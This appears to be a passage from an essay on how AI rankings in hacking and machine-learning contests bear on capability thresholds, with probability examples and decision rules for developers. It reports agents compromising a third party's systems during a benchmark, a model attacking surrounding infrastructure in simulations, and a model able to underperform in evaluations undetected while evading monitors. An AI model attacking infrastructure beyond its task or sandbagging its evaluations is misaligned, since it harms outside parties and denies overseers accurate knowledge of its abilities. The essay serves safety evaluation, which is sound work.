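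Entering the strongest models in a contest also poses a safety problem. OpenAI says that in 2026, agents working on a hacking benchmark compromised the systems of a third party, the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI later used the benchmark's hardest tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. In simulations without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Contest organisers therefore have to confine the agents and check how they obtained each answer. If an agent stole the answers from the scoring system, its rank would be meaningless, although the theft itself would be worrying evidence of skill.

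### Why a weak placement proves little

A high placement in a strong field is good evidence that an AI system has the skill being tested, if the organiser has ruled out leaked answers, human help and selective reporting. But a low placement is poor evidence that the underlying model lacks the skill, because the model may, for example, have refused the task, run out of time or lacked a tool it needed.

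Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain level of hacking skill. A model with that skill would finish in the top 5% of a contest half the time, because its tooling is often inadequate, and a model without it would do so 2% of the time. A top-5% finish then raises the probability that the model has the skill from 30% to 91%, while a lower finish reduces it only to 18%.

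These probabilities assume that the evaluator sees the result of one contest chosen in advance. If the developer enters its model in ten contests and reveals only that the model reached the top 5% at least once, the probability rises only to 70%, because even an unskilled model has an 18% chance of doing so in ten tries. If half of the models without the skill could also finish in the top 5%, as may now be the case in contests with easy puzzles, a high placement would leave the probability at the original 30%.

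Earlier tests have often underestimated what models could do. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles for beginners, solve rates rose from 40% to 92% as researchers designed better agents, although newer models probably contributed too. Poor tooling also limited Palisade's Claude Code agent in Cyber Apocalypse. In the university contest, judging Claude models by only the weakest of the 12 combinations would have badly underestimated what they could do with better software.

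Refusals can also hide a model's ability. Astra's score on the laboratory test rises from 48.4% to 63.5% when OpenAI adjusts for questions the model refused to answer. Both scores are above the indicative threshold, so the adjustment doesn't change the conclusion. If the threshold had been 55%, an evaluator who ignored refusals would have concluded that the model was below it.

A contest's time limit also affects the result. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without offering technical ideas. Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours, on a version that turned out to lack some of the production protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. A 24-hour contest would have ended before the same run produced a working attack.

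Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI reports success against a hardened browser and operating system. The two groups used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI also allowed up to 64 additional agents and web access, whereas Irregular worked without public internet access. If the extra resources explain part of the difference, even a careful professional test can miss an ability that appears when more resources are allowed.

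OpenAI's framework treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. But it also allows the company's Safety Advisory Group to conclude that a model has not reached High when its scores on automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds. That conclusion is easier to defend from those tests than from a contest, because OpenAI says it uses the best available tooling and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and a contest entrant may have used neither.

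A low score would be even less reassuring if the model had deliberately underperformed. In tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. There is no evidence that Astra has done this in a contest, and OpenAI found in other tests that it was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. Still, an evaluator who relies on a low rank has to consider the developer's motives and the model's behaviour.

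A weak result can be useful when the system tested is the one that would be used in practice. If a company plans to deploy an agent with a particular set of tools, and that agent fails in several fair contests, the company has learned much more about its product than about what an attacker could build from the same model in six months.

### When an AI already beats everyone

A contest ranking stops measuring progress once AI agents always come first. Suppose 200 people each have an Elo rating of 1,600 and two agents have ratings of 2,800 and 3,200. If each agent enters a separate contest against these people, the weaker agent should finish first at least 80% of the time and the stronger at least 98%, so a single first place hardly distinguishes them. If the agents competed directly, the stronger one would win about 91% of the time.

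First place among people also does not show how far an agent is from a threshold that people cannot easily reach. Almost no human hacker could satisfy OpenAI's definition of Critical, which involves many hardened systems and flaws of every severity. An agent slightly better than every entrant could win the contest and still fall well short of that threshold, and an agent that had crossed it a year earlier would also place first.

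Evaluators can learn more by recording how quickly the agent solved each task, how many flaws only it found, and whether it solved tasks that every human contestant failed. They can also enter several AI systems in the same contest. But a system's rank among other AI systems is also a relative measure, so it doesn't show how many of them, if any, are dangerous.

OpenAI has replaced people with AI as the reference group in one of its tests. The original MLE-bench placed agents on old Kaggle leaderboards. For MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems, many of them new, OpenAI first generates a set of strong solutions using a special AI setup with extra computing power. It then reports where solutions produced without that setup rank among them. This method can still separate models after they have overtaken most human competitors, but it doesn't measure how a model compares with a person. A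 model at the 50th percentile has matched the middle of a set of AI solutions, and the same model will drop to a lower percentile if OpenAI later improves the setup that generates those solutions.

For cyber thresholds, testing models on harder targets is probably more useful than creating a new ranking. Results against defended systems can be interpreted without a human baseline, and they relate more directly to OpenAI's definitions. Human contestants are still useful for showing how difficult those targets are.

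### Three decision rules

A developer could use placements in three ways. Under an automatic trigger, the developer applies stronger safeguards to any agent that finishes above a preset rank. Under a testing rule, the developer must run a fuller evaluation of any agent that ranks high before deciding whether to apply those safeguards. Under a combined assessment, the developer tests every important model regardless of placement and considers the placement alongside the other evidence.

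| Rule | Mediocre agent with a lucky high rank | Capable model with poor tooling | System that beats every human entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | False alarm | Missed | Always triggers, even if real targets are much harder |
| Prompt for fuller testing | Unnecessary testing, then probably cleared | Missed unless something else prompts a test | Always prompts testing |
| One input among several | Other results should outweigh the rank | Caught if the other tests use better tooling | Placement adds little |

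The automatic trigger is simple and hard for a developer to dispute, but it could raise false alarms. Under OpenAI's framework, one lucky contest result could stop development if the trigger is for a Critical threshold, and stronger safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate security work. The rule also misses any model that performs badly or is not entered, and it gives developers a strong reason not to enter their models.

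Requiring fuller testing makes a lucky placement much less burdensome for the developer, who can clear the agent without changing its safeguards. But if nothing else can prompt a test, a poorly tooled agent still goes untested. If a system wins every contest, the rule means routinely testing each new version, and the placement no longer helps decide which versions need it.

To illustrate the errors, suppose that 300 of 1,000 systems have reached the threshold. As before, half of the capable systems and 2% of the others finish in the top 5%. Fuller testing identifies 90% of the capable systems and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

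| Rule | Systems given fuller tests | Correctly flagged | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | 0 | 150 | 150 | 14 |
| Fuller testing only after a high rank | 164 | 135 | 165 | 1 |
| Fuller testing for every system | 1,000 | 270 | 30 | 35 |

Testing only after a high rank nearly eliminates false alarms but misses even more of the capable systems than the automatic trigger does. Evaluating every system requires the most testing and produces the most false alarms, but misses only 30 capable systems. For harms as severe as those in OpenAI's framework, fewer misses are probably worth the extra testing.

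The last row uses the fuller tests alone, and adding placements can improve on it. Of the systems that those tests clear, about 28 would place high, and 15 of the 28 would have reached the threshold, so all 28 are worth re-examining. Of the systems that the tests flag, 169 would place low, but 135 of them would still have reached the threshold, so a low placement is not a good reason to overrule the tests.

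This calculation assumes that errors in contests and fuller tests are unrelated. But a model that refuses to attack anything could do badly in both, in which case the combination would miss more than calculated. Contests add the most when an outside team enters the model using its own tools, since that team may find abilities the developer's tests missed.

A combined assessment also gives developers a lot of discretion. They can dismiss a high placement as luck or human help, and sometimes they will be right. A reasonable compromise is for developers to test every major model on a schedule and commit in advance to further testing whenever a model achieves a strong, verified placement. If a developer then decided that the model was below the threshold, it would have to publish its reasons. Under OpenAI's existing procedure, the Safety Advisory Group could order the further testing as one of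 the framework's "deep dives", which include expert testing and independent evaluations.
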